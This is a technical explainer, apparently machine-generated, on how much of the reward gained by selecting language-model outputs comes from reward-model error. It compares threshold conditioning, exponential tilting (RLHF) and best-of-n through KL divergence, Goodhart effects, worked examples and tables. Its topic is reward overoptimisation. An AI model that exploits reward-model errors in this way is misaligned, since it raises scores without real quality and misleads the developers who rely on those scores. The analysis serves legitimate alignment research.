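# How much of the selected reward is reward-model error: keeping outputs above a threshold compared with exponential tilting

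## True reward, reward-model error and two ways of selecting on a score

A reward model is a neural network that assigns numerical scores to a language model's outputs. Developers train it on human comparisons between pairs of outputs, so that the score predicts which of two answers people would prefer, and then use the scores to steer the language model. The predictions are never perfect. Suppose a language model writes a hundred answers to one medical question, and the developer keeps the ten with the highest scores. Those ten will have a higher average score than the full hundred, partly because better answers tend to score higher and partly because the reward model overrated some answers, perhaps because they were long or sounded confident.

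How much of the rise in score is real improvement and how much is overrating depends on the reward model, and can also depend on how the developer uses the score. One method keeps every answer above a cut-off. Another keeps every answer possible but makes high-scoring ones more likely, by a factor that grows exponentially with the score. This is roughly the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training language models on human preferences. Even when the two methods move a model equally far from where it started, the proportion of the rise that is due to error can differ.

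### True reward plus error

For a given prompt, a language model is a probability distribution over possible outputs. The base policy is that distribution before any selection on reward. Each output has a true reward V, which is how good it really is by the standard the developer cares about, and a proxy reward R, which is the reward model's score. The reward-model error X is the difference between them, so

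R = V + X.

This equation holds by definition, because X is whatever remains after subtracting V from R. X can be the same every time the reward model scores a given output, so it need not be noise. V and X have a joint distribution because the base policy produces different outputs. All the assumptions are about this joint distribution, including how widely X spreads, how common its extreme values are, and whether it tends to be high where V is low.

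The subtraction requires V and R to be in the same units, which isn't guaranteed. In *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) write a proxy score as human-rated quality plus error only where the two share a rating scale, and they note that learned rewards need not be on the same scale as human ratings. They also let the error covary with quality instead of assuming independence.

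Nobody observes V directly in ordinary use, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They used it to label pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They shifted all the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and rescaled them to make them comparable. Since every answer has both scores, the error can be calculated as the proxy score minus the gold score.

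### Threshold conditioning and exponential tilting

Threshold conditioning means sampling from the base policy and keeping only outputs with R at or above a threshold t. If q is the fraction kept, each kept output becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and all other outputs have probability zero. Statisticians would call this a form of rejection sampling, but Gao and colleagues use that name for best-of-n, which is described below. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) suggests interpreting threshold conditioning as a satisficing agent, one that settles for any acceptable option and picks among them at random.

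Exponential tilting multiplies each output's base probability by exp(βR) and then divides by a constant so that the probabilities sum to one:

tilted probability of y = base probability of y × exp(βR(y)) / Z, where Z is the base-policy average of exp(βR).

The tilt strength β sets how strongly the selection favors high scores. At β = 0, the distribution is the same as the base policy. As β grows, probability concentrates on the highest-scoring outputs, but every output the base policy could produce keeps a nonzero probability.

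Comparing the schemes fairly requires a common measure of how far each has moved the model. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(new probability / base probability) over outputs drawn from the new distribution. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Threshold conditioning that keeps a fraction q of outputs multiplies the probability of each kept output by 1/q, so the divergence is log(1/q). This is 0.69 nats for keeping the top half of outputs and 4.6 nats for keeping the top hundredth.

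KL divergence is also where the exponential comes from. RLHF typically rewards a policy for its expected score and charges it for straying from the base policy, so the objective is the expected R minus (1/β) times the KL divergence. For any policy μ, a line of algebra turns this objective into

(1/β) log Z − (1/β) × KL(μ ‖ tilted policy).

The first term does not depend on μ. The second is never positive, and reaches zero only when μ is the tilted policy itself, so the tilt is the unique optimum. It follows that no other policy with the same KL divergence has a higher expected score. (Papers disagree on notation here. Kwa and colleagues write β for the penalty coefficient, which is 1/β in the notation above, so for them a small β means strong optimisation.)

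Real training only approximates this optimum. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) calls the tilt a "simplifying assumption" about what post-training produces. When Choi and colleagues fine-tuned a model on preferences, the measured gain was about half what an ideal tilt would have given at the same KL divergence. For the same reason, KL divergence is an imperfect measure of optimisation. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, and noted that changes to a policy that are unrelated to reward can still increase the divergence. The two idealised schemes avoid this because they reweight outputs only by score.

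In a simple example, a base policy gives four equally likely answers, which score 0, 1, 2 and 3. Keeping only the top two produces a KL divergence from the base policy of log 2, or 0.69 nats. Exponential tilting with β of about 1.45 produces the same divergence.

| Answer | Score R | Base policy | Threshold conditioning | Exponential tilting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 25% | 0% | 1% |
| B | 1 | 25% | 0% | 4% |
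| C | 2 | 25% | 50% | 18% |
| D | 3 | 25% | 50% | 77% |

The average score rises from 1.5 to 2.5 under the threshold and to 2.70 under the tilt. The tilt leaves a little probability on A and B and puts much more on D.

### Best-of-n as a softened threshold

Much of the evidence on language models concerns a third method, best-of-n: draw n outputs from the base policy and return the one with the highest score. It needs no training, which explains much of its popularity, and it behaves like a threshold with a blurred edge. Let F(r) be the share of base-policy outputs that score r or less. The best of n draws scores at most r only if all n of them do, which happens with probability F(r)^n. Differentiating gives the ratio of new to base probability at score r:

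n · F(r)^(n−1).

Best-of-n with n = 16 makes the highest-scoring output 16 times as likely, an output at the 90th percentile about 3.3 times as likely, and the median output about 2,000 times less likely. No output becomes more than n times as likely. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) uses this fact to bound how much best-of-n can amplify a reward model's mistakes in ranking pairs of answers.

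The KL divergence of best-of-n from the base policy is at most log n − (n−1)/n. For n = 16 this bound is 1.84 nats, the same as the divergence from keeping the top 16% of outputs. Researchers treated the formula as exact for years, until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, even if the selected policy always returns the better output, but the formula gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000. The bound is nearly exact when every output is so rare that n² times the probability of the most likely one is much less than one. Long free-form answers usually meet that condition at moderate n, but short answers such as yes or no do not.

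Best-of-n is also a form of exponential tilting, but it tilts on the logarithm of the score's rank, F(r), while RLHF aims at a tilt on the score itself. The best-of-n ratio to the base policy equals n·exp((n−1) log F(r)). *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) proves that the policy that wins most often against the base policy at a fixed divergence is a tilt on the rank. Best-of-n and threshold conditioning with a fixed kept fraction depend only on the order of the scores, so stretching the gaps between the top scores changes the result of a tilt on the raw score but not the result of either of these methods.

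*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) shows that, for a given n of at least 2 and scores without ties, best-of-n and exponential tilting coincide for exactly one family of score distributions, where scores have a hard maximum and thin out exponentially below it. The paper also proves that, when the reward adds up along the sequence, the divergence per token between best-of-n and the tilt vanishes as outputs get longer, though the divergence over the whole output can still be sizeable. Soft best-of-n, which picks among the n draws at random with weights exponential in the score, imitates the tilt more closely. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that its divergence from the true tilt shrinks at least as fast as 1/n.

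### Light and heavy tails

How often X takes very large values matters a great deal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that whether optimising a measure harms the goal depends critically on the tail of the discrepancy between the two. Only the upper tail matters when selecting for high scores, because selection rarely keeps outputs that the reward model badly underrates.

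An error X is light-tailed if the average of exp(sX) is finite for some positive s, and heavy-tailed if it is infinite for every positive s. The normal distribution is light-tailed, and its average is finite for every s. The exponential distribution is the boundary case. It is light-tailed, but with mean 1 the average is finite only for s below 1. Power laws and the lognormal distribution are heavy-tailed.

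The probability of a very large value differs enormously between distributions. A standard normal variable exceeds 10 with probability about 10⁻²³. The probability is about 1 in 22,000 for an exponential variable with mean 1, and 1 in 100 for a power-law variable that starts at 1 and exceeds x with probability 1/x². Kwa and colleagues mention a well-known consequence of heavy tails: when the sum of two independent heavy-tailed variables is large, it is usually because one of them is extreme, not because both are moderately large.

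The definition uses an exponential average because the constant Z in tilting is also one, the average of exp(βR). If R is heavy-tailed, Z is infinite for every positive β and the tilted policy does not exist. A language model with a length limit has finitely many outputs, so its errors are bounded and Z is finite. Kwa and colleagues therefore treat an error as effectively heavy-tailed when it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its actual range.

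### Regressional and extremal Goodhart effects

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Scott Garrabrant's 2017 post *Goodhart Taxonomy* split it into four mechanisms. The causal one arises when someone intervenes on the proxy, not when they only select cases where the proxy is high. The adversarial one requires another agent that games the measure. The regressional and extremal effects require only selection, so threshold conditioning and tilting can both produce them.

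In regressional Goodhart, selecting for a high proxy reward R = V + X selects for both high true reward V and high error X, so true reward rises by less than the proxy. Garrabrant's example is height as a proxy for basketball ability. Height helps, but the best player in the league was only 6'3" at the time, and a random seven-footer in their twenties would probably not be as good.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when the relation between proxy and goal changes at extreme values of the proxy. For example, height is a proxy for basketball ability, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8'11", grew to that height because of a pituitary disorder. He needed leg braces to walk and would have struggled to play basketball. In Garrabrant's mathematical example, the proxy and goal are correlated normal variables, restricted to points inside a large circle. Picking the highest proxy value out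 of a few draws also improves the goal. With enough draws, the selected point is at the edge of the circle, where the proxy is at its maximum and the goal is near zero.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, state these ideas more formally and model selection as a threshold on the metric. In their regressional case, the metric equals the goal plus normally distributed noise. They divide the extremal case in two. In one, the metric rests on a simplified relationship that was accurate enough only for ordinary cases. In the other, the relation between metric and goal is different in the extreme region. Faulty measurement can cause this difference, as when a wind gauge reads too low above the speeds it was designed for. A change in the underlying process can also cause it. For instance, the relation between height and wind speed changes above the lowest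 layer of the atmosphere. For reward models, Gao and colleagues suggest answer length as an extremal example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

Both effects can be described using the expected error at a score, m(r), which is the average of X among base-policy outputs with proxy reward r. The average true reward of these outputs is r − m(r). Under a purely regressional effect, m(r) rises steadily with r but more slowly than r, so outputs with higher scores are still better on average. An extremal effect is a break in that pattern at high r. If m(r) starts to rise faster than r, average true reward falls as the score increases.

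Some people object that the regressional effect is ordinary regression to the mean and shouldn't be called Goodhart's law. A seven-footer is still better at basketball, on average, than someone of 6'3", and height was an imperfect measure before anyone selected on it and is no worse afterwards. On this view, the label should cover only failures beyond what the imperfect correlation already implied. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) complicates the objection. It considers a normally distributed goal and a normally distributed discrepancy, with the goal having the larger variance, and conditions on the metric exceeding a rising threshold. The expected goal grows without limit, in proportion to the threshold, but the correlation between metric and goal among the cases that pass shrinks towards zero. In this case, which the paper calls "benign" Goodhart,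 selecting on the metric still improves the goal, even though the metric stops distinguishing among the selected cases.

The distinction between regressional and extremal effects matters in practice, though much of this dispute is about terminology. A developer can estimate a regressional shortfall from ordinary outputs and correct for it, but those outputs may show almost no sign of an extremal break. Garrabrant therefore advises still taking the option with the highest proxy value when the effect is purely regressional, and choosing one below the maximum when it is extremal.

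### The error share

The error share is the rise in expected error X divided by the rise in expected score R, both measured from the base policy. If selection raises the average score by 2 points and the average true reward by 1.5, the average error rises by 0.5 and the error share is 25%. If the average score rises by 2 while the average true reward falls by 0.5, the average error rises by 2.5 and the share is 125%. A share above 100% means selection lowered the average true reward.

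The four earlier answers show that the share of the selected reward that is error can depend on whether we select with a threshold or with exponential tilting. We keep their scores at 0, 1, 2 and 3 and split them into true reward and error in two different ways.

| | V of A, B, C, D | X of A, B, C, D | Error share, threshold | Error share, tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First split | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 50% | 37% |
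| Second split | 0, 1, 2, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 2 | 50% | 86% |

The scores, the divergence, the selected probabilities and the base-policy averages of V and X are the same in both rows. Threshold conditioning gives the same average error in both cases because it weights C and D equally and their total error is the same. The tilt puts most of its weight on D, so it does well when the error on D is modest and badly when error makes up most of D's score.

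## What decides the error share when the divergence is equal

The two splits of the four-answer example differed only in m(r), the expected error at each score, and that difference reversed which scheme had the larger error share. No other feature of the error affects averages, and whether m(r) curves upwards or downwards largely determines which scheme has the larger share.

### The mix of outputs at each score does not change

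Some base-policy outputs that score exactly 2 are really worth 2, and others are worth 1 or less but got an inflated score. A threshold at 1.5 makes every score-2 output 1/q times as likely, while a tilt multiplies the probability of each by exp(2β)/Z. Neither multiplier depends on whether the reward model overrated the output, so the overrated fraction of score-2 outputs is the same before and after selection.

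*Steered Not Stirred* (Sargood, Gallup and colleagues, 2026) proves that exponential tilting doesn't change the average of any quantity among outputs with the same score, and calls this level-set invariance. Tilting multiplies the probabilities of all those outputs by the same factor, which cancels when we compute the average. The factor also cancels for a threshold, at every score the threshold keeps.

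Write w(r) for the multiplier at score r. It is exp(βr)/Z for the tilt, and for the threshold it is 1/q at or above t and zero below. Then

expected error after selection = base-policy average of w(R) · m(R).

The expected error is the average of m under the new distribution of scores, so the two schemes can differ in expected error only by weighting scores differently. How widely X scatters around m(r) doesn't affect this average. For example, m(2) = 1 whether a reward model gives a score of 2 only to answers worth exactly 1 or equally often to answers worth 2 and answers worth 0.

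Because w averages to 1 under the base policy, subtracting the base-policy averages leaves covariances:

error share = Cov(m(R), w(R)) / Cov(R, w(R)).

Sargood and colleagues prove the matching identity for true reward, which rises by exactly the covariance between V and w. This covariance is the correlation between V and w multiplied by their standard deviations, so a scheme can raise true reward more by varying w more or by correlating it more closely with V. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) proves a similar split for agents that imitate only their successful runs. When these agents judge success by a proxy, such as a return above some threshold, the gain relative to using real success is a ratio of selection strengths times the correlation between true and proxy advantages.

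The scatter does affect how closely selection on R can match selection on V. For weak tilts, Sargood and colleagues show that the KL divergence from a tilt on true reward to a tilt on the proxy is approximately (β²/2) Var(X). Part of this variance is the average scatter of X among outputs with the same score, which no function of the score can remove. The rest is the variance of m(R), which a developer who knew m could remove by selecting on r − m(r) instead of r. If r − m(r) increases with r, this correction leaves the order of the outputs unchanged, so a threshold that keeps a fixed fraction selects the same outputs. The correction still changes the tilt unless m is constant.

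### The divergence of each scheme

KL divergence is the average of log w over selected outputs. For a threshold this is the log(1/q) given earlier. For the tilt, let Λ(β) = log Z, the logarithm of the base-policy average of exp(βR). Then log w(r) = βr − Λ(β). The derivative Λ′(β) is the expected score under the tilt, so the divergence is

βΛ′(β) − Λ(β).

The tilt's divergence increases with β at the rate βΛ″(β), where Λ″(β) is the variance of the score under the tilt. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) derive this rate for exponential families in general in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. So with finitely many outputs, exactly one β gives the same divergence as keeping a fraction q, as long as q is larger than the share of outputs that tie for the top score. Balasundaram and Rameshwar fix a limit on the divergence and choose the tilt's β to reach it.

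These formulas are for one prompt. Across many prompts, a fixed q gives the same divergence on each, whereas a fixed β gives a larger divergence on prompts whose scores are more spread out.

### How far other policies fall short of the tilt

The algebra that makes the tilt the optimum of the RLHF objective also measures how much expected score any other policy gives up. If a policy μ has the same divergence from the base policy as the tilt, the penalty terms cancel and leave

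E_tilt[R] − E_μ[R] = KL(μ ‖ tilt) / β.

In the four-answer example, the threshold's divergence from the matched tilt is 0.295 nats and β is 1.446, so the threshold's expected score should be 0.20 lower than the tilt's. This matches the computed scores of 2.50 for the threshold and 2.70 for the tilt. The argument extends to many prompts, where using the same β for every prompt gives the highest average score for a given average divergence.

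Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, use an inequality that follows from the same algebra to bound any policy's gain in expected reward. If rewards under the base policy are normal with standard deviation σ, a policy with divergence K gains at most σ√(2K).

The tilt gets the most R for its divergence, but it isn't necessarily optimal for true reward, because how much of that R is V depends on m.

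### The tilt favours both ends

At equal divergence, the tilt gives more probability than the threshold to outputs scoring below the cut-off t, because its multiplier w is positive there and the threshold's is 0. Above t, the threshold's multiplier is constant at 1/q, while the tilt's rises with the score, starting below 1/q and crossing it once. The tilt's multiplier must start below 1/q because otherwise its probabilities would sum to more than one. It must later exceed 1/q because otherwise the average of log w would be less than log(1/q) and the divergences would not match.

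The tilt's probability minus the threshold's is therefore positive at low scores, negative in a middle band and positive at the top. The middle band runs from the cut-off to the tilt's expected score. It ends there because the tilt's log w is linear in r and averages log(1/q) over selected outputs, so it equals log(1/q) exactly at the expected score. In the example the expected score is 2.70, so C (score 2) is in the band and D (score 3) is above it.

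The same pattern holds when the two schemes have equal expected scores instead of equal divergences. If the tilt's multiplier never exceeded 1/q, the tilt would differ from the threshold scheme only by moving probability from above t to below it, so its expected score would be lower.

### Curvature decides which scheme selects more error

When the expected scores are equal and m is convex, meaning that it bends upwards, the tilt selects at least as much error as the threshold. A straight line through m at the two edges of the middle band lies on or above m inside the band and on or below it outside. The tilt has less probability inside the band and more outside, so the average of m minus the line is at least as high under the tilt as under the threshold. The line's average depends only on the expected score, so it is the same under both, and the average of m must be at least as high under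 the tilt.

If m is concave, the signs reverse and tilting selects less error than thresholding. If m is a straight line, both schemes select the same amount. Gao and colleagues derive a straight line for the case where the true reward and the error are independent and normally distributed.

The tilt's scores are larger than the threshold's in convex order, meaning that both have the same mean and every convex function has at least as high an average under the tilt. The pattern of signs is a standard test for this. *Coarse Information Design* (2023) cites a 1985 result by Whitt that uses sign changes between densities to define an even stronger ordering. The tilt and the threshold satisfy that one too, because the difference between their densities changes sign at most twice, however the threshold's density is rescaled.

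At equal KL divergence, the tilt has the higher expected score, so the line no longer has the same average under both schemes. If m is increasing, the line slopes upwards and this difference adds to the tilt's error. An increasing convex m therefore still gives the tilt at least as much error as the threshold. *Variance Contracts* (2020) states the general version, known as the Karlin–Novikoff criterion. If two distribution functions cross once in the right direction and the more variable distribution has the higher mean, every increasing convex function has a higher average under that distribution.

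Either scheme can give the higher true reward. The tilt gives a higher average score, but more of that score may be error. Suppose answers A, B and C have no error. If D's error is 0.5, the average true reward is 2.32 under the tilt and 2.25 under the threshold. If D's error is 2, the averages are 1.17 and 1.50. They are equal when D's error is about 0.76.

The comparison of error shares is cleaner. At equal divergence, a convex m gives the tilt at least as large an error share as the threshold, even if m is not increasing. To see why, take each scheme's w − 1, which is its change in relative probability, and divide it by that scheme's rise in expected score. The base-policy average of m times this scaled change is the scheme's error share. Now subtract the threshold's scaled change from the tilt's:

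- Below t the difference is positive, because the tilt keeps some probability there and has the larger rise in score.
- Above t the difference increases with r, so it can change sign at most once there.
- The difference averages to zero, and so does its product with R. These two conditions force the pattern of positive, negative, positive.

The straight-line argument then applies again. If m is concave, the error share is no larger under the tilt than under the threshold, and if m is a straight line, the two shares are equal.

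The slope of m is the fraction of each extra point of score that is error, on average, among base-policy outputs. If the slope is 0.3, outputs that score one point higher have on average 0.3 more error and 0.7 more true reward. If m is convex, that fraction grows as the score rises.

When m is convex in some places and concave in others, there is no general rule for which method has the higher error share. In the first split of the example, m is 0, 0, 1, 1, so it rises only between B and C. The threshold starts keeping outputs at C and includes all of the error there, while the tilt puts only 18% of its probability on C. The tilt therefore had the lower share. In the second split, m is 0, 0, 0, 2, which is convex, and the tilt had the higher share.

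When a tilt gets slightly stronger, the error share of the resulting gain in score is the slope from regressing X on R under the current tilted distribution. True reward stops rising when the covariance between V and R under the tilt reaches zero. Khalaf and colleagues find the same condition for soft best-of-n, after converting scores to percentiles. Raising a threshold slightly discards the outputs at the cut-off, so true reward keeps rising as long as those outputs have lower true reward, on average, than the kept outputs as a whole.

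### What to hold equal

KL divergence is one of several quantities we could hold equal. The table fixes the threshold to keep the top half of the four answers and matches the tilt to it in three ways. The largest multiplier is the largest factor by which a scheme increases any output's probability.

| | β | KL (nats) | Expected score | Largest multiplier | Error share, first split | Error share, second split |
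|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | – | 0.69 | 2.50 | 2.0 | 50% | 50% |
| Tilt, equal KL | 1.45 | 0.69 | 2.70 | 3.1 | 37% | 86% |
| Tilt, equal expected score | 1.01 | 0.45 | 2.50 | 2.6 | 38% | 80% |
| Tilt, equal largest multiplier | 0.61 | 0.20 | 2.19 | 2.0 | 39% | 72% |

Comparing the schemes at equal KL divergence suits a developer who has decided how far a model may move from its starting point and wants to know how the schemes differ at that distance. It also matches RLHF, whose objective penalizes KL divergence.

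Matching on expected score is the better choice for someone who has two selected models with the same average score and wants to know which is actually better. The tilt then has the lower divergence, because it minimizes KL among policies with the same expected score. Khalaf and colleagues use this matching to assess best-of-Poisson, a version of best-of-n with a random number of samples. With scores converted to percentiles, they find that it has at most 0.007 nats more KL than a tilt with the same expected score. The conversion matters when applying such results to the error share, because it changes both the tilt and the shape of m.

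Matching the schemes on their largest multiplier, which limits how much more common either can make any single bad output, changes the comparison more. If no multiplier under the tilt exceeds 1/q, the tilt gives every output above the cut-off at most as much probability as the threshold does, and gives more to everything below. The threshold then has the higher expected score and, for any increasing m, more error. If scores have no upper limit, no tilt can keep its multipliers below 1/q. A developer could instead truncate the tilt, as the rejection sampler in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) does, to limit how many times more likely any output can become than under the base policy.

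The rule about convexity and error shares fails under this kind of matching. Suppose 10% of outputs score −10, 40% score 0, 50% score 1 and about one in a billion scores 100. The error is zero at scores up to 0 and equals the score above that, so m is increasing and convex. Keeping the top half gives an error share of 33%, while a tilt that at most doubles the probability of any output gives 7%. The rare outputs at 100 limit β to about 0.007, and most of the gain from such a weak tilt comes from slightly reducing the probability of the −10s, which have no error. At equal KL, the tilt would have the larger share.

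### Is KL divergence a fair yardstick?

Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare how much different methods optimise. As noted earlier, changes unrelated to reward can increase the divergence. A very small but well-aimed change can also alter behaviour a lot while adding little KL divergence. They suggest using the proxy score instead, and found that reinforcement learning and best-of-n looked more alike when compared on it.

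For trained policies the first point seems right. The divergence between two policies splits exactly into two terms:

KL between outputs = KL between scores + average KL among outputs with the same score.

The second term is zero for threshold conditioning and the exact tilt, but it can be large for a trained policy, for instance if the policy has adopted a different writing style among answers that the reward model rates equally. Such a shift can also change the mix of V and X at a given score, so that m no longer predicts the policy's error.

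There is some evidence that KL works as a common scale for methods close to this ideal. Aouad and colleagues trained proxy reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on preferences from a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The same form of scaling law fitted the gain in true reward for both best-of-n and tilting, with R² between 97% and 99%. In this law, the gain grows roughly with the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of training comparisons, whichever is smaller.

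The point about well-aimed changes applies even to the ideal schemes. Making a one-in-a-million output 1% of all selected outputs takes only about 0.08 nats of KL. Two schemes with equal KL can therefore favor rare outputs to different degrees, so the largest factor by which a scheme multiplies any output's probability also matters to anyone mainly worried about rare outputs.

At equal KL, the tilt reaches a higher score than the threshold, so its extra error could be due to harder optimisation. This matters when comparing raw amounts of error, but much less when comparing error shares, because the share divides the error by the rise in score. When m is convex or concave throughout, comparing the schemes at equal KL and at equal expected score gives the same answer about which has the larger share. When m is convex in some places and concave in others, the two comparisons can disagree, so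 both are worth reporting.

### Independent reward and error stay independent only under the tilt

Two schemes with the same error share can still select quite different outputs, because the share is a ratio of averages. If V and X are independent under the base policy, they remain independent under the tilt, because its multiplier exp(βR) equals exp(βV) · exp(βX) and so acts on each separately. Λ is then the sum of one function for V and one for X, and the divergence is the sum of the divergence from tilting V and the divergence from tilting X. The expected error under the tilt is the derivative of X's function at β, so it depends on the distribution of V only through the choice of β.

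A threshold makes V and X negatively related among the kept outputs. A kept output with true reward v must have an error of at least t − v, so outputs with lower true reward need larger errors to pass. This is Berkson's paradox, which also explains why two unrelated qualities can look like a trade-off among applicants whom a school admitted based on the sum of the two.

Let the true value V and the error X each be 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently, and keep outputs that score at least 1. Three equally likely combinations remain. Every kept output with V = 0 has X = 1, but only half of those with V = 1 do. A tilt with the same divergence, 0.29 nats, raises the probability of X = 1 to 76% whatever V is. The error share is still 50% under both schemes, because V and X have the same distribution and each accounts on average for half of any score, so m(r) is the straight line r/2. The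 schemes differ in which worthless outputs (V = 0) they let through. All of those that pass the threshold have X = 1, whereas about a quarter of those produced under the tilt have no error and appear only because the tilt never rules anything out.

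## Light-tailed error: equal shares for Gaussian error, unequal shares for exponential error

If V and X are independent and normally distributed, m(r) is a straight line, and threshold conditioning and exponential tilting have the same error share at every strength. If the error is instead exponential, which is still light-tailed, and V is normal, m(r) bends upwards. Exponential tilting then has the larger error share, and beyond fairly weak selection it also gives less true reward for the same KL divergence.

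### The regressional identity

Let b be the fraction of the score's variance that comes from error:

b = Var(X) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

The covariance of X with R is Var(X), because V and X are independent, so X − bR has zero covariance with R. For jointly normal variables, zero covariance implies independence, which means X − bR has the same average at every score. Therefore

m(r) = E[X] + b · (r − E[R]).

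Gao and colleagues prove the same identity for true reward, which rises by 1 − b for each extra point of score. Since m is a line with slope b, the error share is b for any scheme that reweights outputs by score alone, including best-of-n, no matter how strongly it selects.

For example, suppose Var(V) = 0.64 and Var(X) = 0.36, so the score has variance 1, and we keep the top 1% of outputs. The divergence is 4.605 nats and the cut-off is 2.326 above the mean score. A tilt of strength β raises the mean score by β, leaves the variance unchanged and has divergence β²/2, so the tilt with the same divergence has β = 3.035.

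| At 4.605 nats | Gain in score | Gain in true reward | Gain in error | Error share | Correlation of V and X | Correlation of V and R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 2.665 | 1.71 | 0.96 | 36% | −0.81 | 0.38 |
| Tilt | 3.035 | 1.94 | 1.09 | 36% | 0 | 0.80 |

The tilt gives more true reward here simply because it reaches a higher score, and 64% of any gain in score is real.

Under the tilt, the gains in true reward and error are both proportional to the square root of the KL divergence (√KL). Gao and colleagues found that their proxy scores also rose roughly in proportion to √KL, so they attribute the gap between the slope of the proxy score and the initial slope of the gold score to the regressional effect. They also calculate that, under simplifying assumptions, retraining the reward model on fresh feedback between rounds of training would not shrink this part of the gap. The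 identity can't explain a fall in true reward, because b is always below 1. When their gold scores fell, they concluded that the noise must have a different distribution or that another kind of Goodhart effect was present.

Gao and colleagues also prove an approximate version for non-normal errors that lie in a narrow range, provided V is normal. Suppose V and X have mean zero. An output with score r and error x has true reward r − x, and for small x the density of V at r − x is about 1 + xr/Var(V) times its density at r. At high scores, positive errors are therefore slightly more common than negative ones, and m(r) is approximately r · Var(X)/Var(V). This matches the identity when Var(X) is small.

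This approximation holds at a fixed score as the errors shrink, so it is unreliable at extreme scores. If the error is +δ or −δ with equal probability, the exact formula is m(r) = δ · tanh(δr/Var(V)), which is nearly linear near the average score and levels off at δ. An error of ±0.6 has the same variance, 0.36, as the normal error in the example. At a score of 2.33, the ±0.6 error averages 0.59, while the normal error averages 0.84. Bounded, independent error is therefore less serious than normal error under strong selection, because the expected error stops growing while the score can keep rising.

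### Equal shares, different outputs

The last two columns of the table show how much the two schemes differ in their effect on individual outputs. The correlation of −0.81 between V and X under the threshold is Berkson's paradox again. Tilting avoids it because V and X stay independent.

The correlation between V and R falls from 0.80 to 0.38 among the kept outputs. El-Mhamdi and Hoang, who use this correlation to test whether a measure has stopped being a good measure, prove that it shrinks towards zero extremely slowly as the threshold rises. Under the tilt, the correlation stays at 0.80 at every strength, although the error share is 36% under both schemes. The test can therefore give different results for two schemes that divide the gain in score identically. The expected goal is more informative. In the normal case that Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse, it keeps growing with the threshold,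 at 1 − b times the threshold when goal and discrepancy are independent.

In this example, the tilt has a higher average but also produces more bad outputs. About 24% of its outputs score below the threshold's cut-off. About 0.8% have below-average true reward, compared with about 0.04% of the outputs that pass the threshold. A developer who cares more about avoiding poor answers than about the average could reasonably prefer the threshold, even though the error shares are equal.

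### Exponential error

Now let V be standard normal and X be exponential with mean 1, still independent of V. The reward model overrates every output, usually by a little but by more than 3 points for about one output in twenty. The average overrating of 1 cancels when we measure gains relative to the base policy.

Among outputs that score r, the density of the error at x is proportional to exp(−x) · exp(−(r − x)²/2), for x of at least zero. Completing the square turns this into a normal density with mean r − 1 and variance 1, cut off below zero. With φ for the standard normal density and Φ for its cumulative probability, the average of that distribution is

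m(r) = r − 1 + φ(r − 1)/Φ(r − 1).

The slope of m is the variance of the cut-off normal, which rises from 0 at very low scores towards 1 at very high ones. So m is convex, and by the rule from the previous section, the tilt's error share is at least as large as the threshold's at equal divergence. The average true reward at a score, r − m(r), is −0.53 at a score of 0, 0.20 at 1, 0.71 at 2 and 0.94 at 3, and it stays below 1 at every score.

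An output can pass a threshold t in two ways. Its true reward may be at least t, which has probability 1 − Φ(t). Otherwise its true reward is some v below t and its error must be at least t − v, which has probability exp(−(t − v)). Averaging the second case over v gives

q = 1 − Φ(t) + e^(1/2−t) · Φ(t − 1).

A similar integral gives the expected true reward of the kept outputs:

e^(1/2−t) · Φ(t − 1) / q.

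The numerator is the probability that an output passes only because of its error. In this example, the expected true reward among kept outputs therefore equals the fraction of them whose true reward is below the threshold. This means the expected true reward can't exceed 1, though it approaches 1 as t rises.

The tilt has simpler formulas because it acts on V and X separately. V becomes normal with mean β and variance 1. X becomes exponential with mean 1/(1 − β), provided β is below 1. This gives

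- gain in true reward: β
- gain in error: β/(1 − β)
- KL divergence: β²/2 + log(1 − β) + β/(1 − β)
- error share: 1/(2 − β).

Under exponential tilting, error's share of the selected reward starts at 50%, as expected from the variances alone, and climbs towards 100% as β approaches 1. The table compares this share with the shares for thresholds of 0, 1, 3 and 5. In each pair of numbers, the threshold comes first.

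| Threshold t | Kept fraction | KL (nats) | Gain in true reward | Gain in error | Error share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 0.27 | 0.34 / 0.42 | 0.18 / 0.73 | 34% / 63% |
| 1 | 46% | 0.77 | 0.66 / 0.60 | 0.52 / 1.51 | 44% / 72% |
| 3 | 8.2% | 2.51 | 0.98 / 0.79 | 2.02 / 3.75 | 67% / 83% |
| 5 | 1.1% | 4.50 | 1.00 / 0.86 | 4.00 / 6.09 | 80% / 88% |

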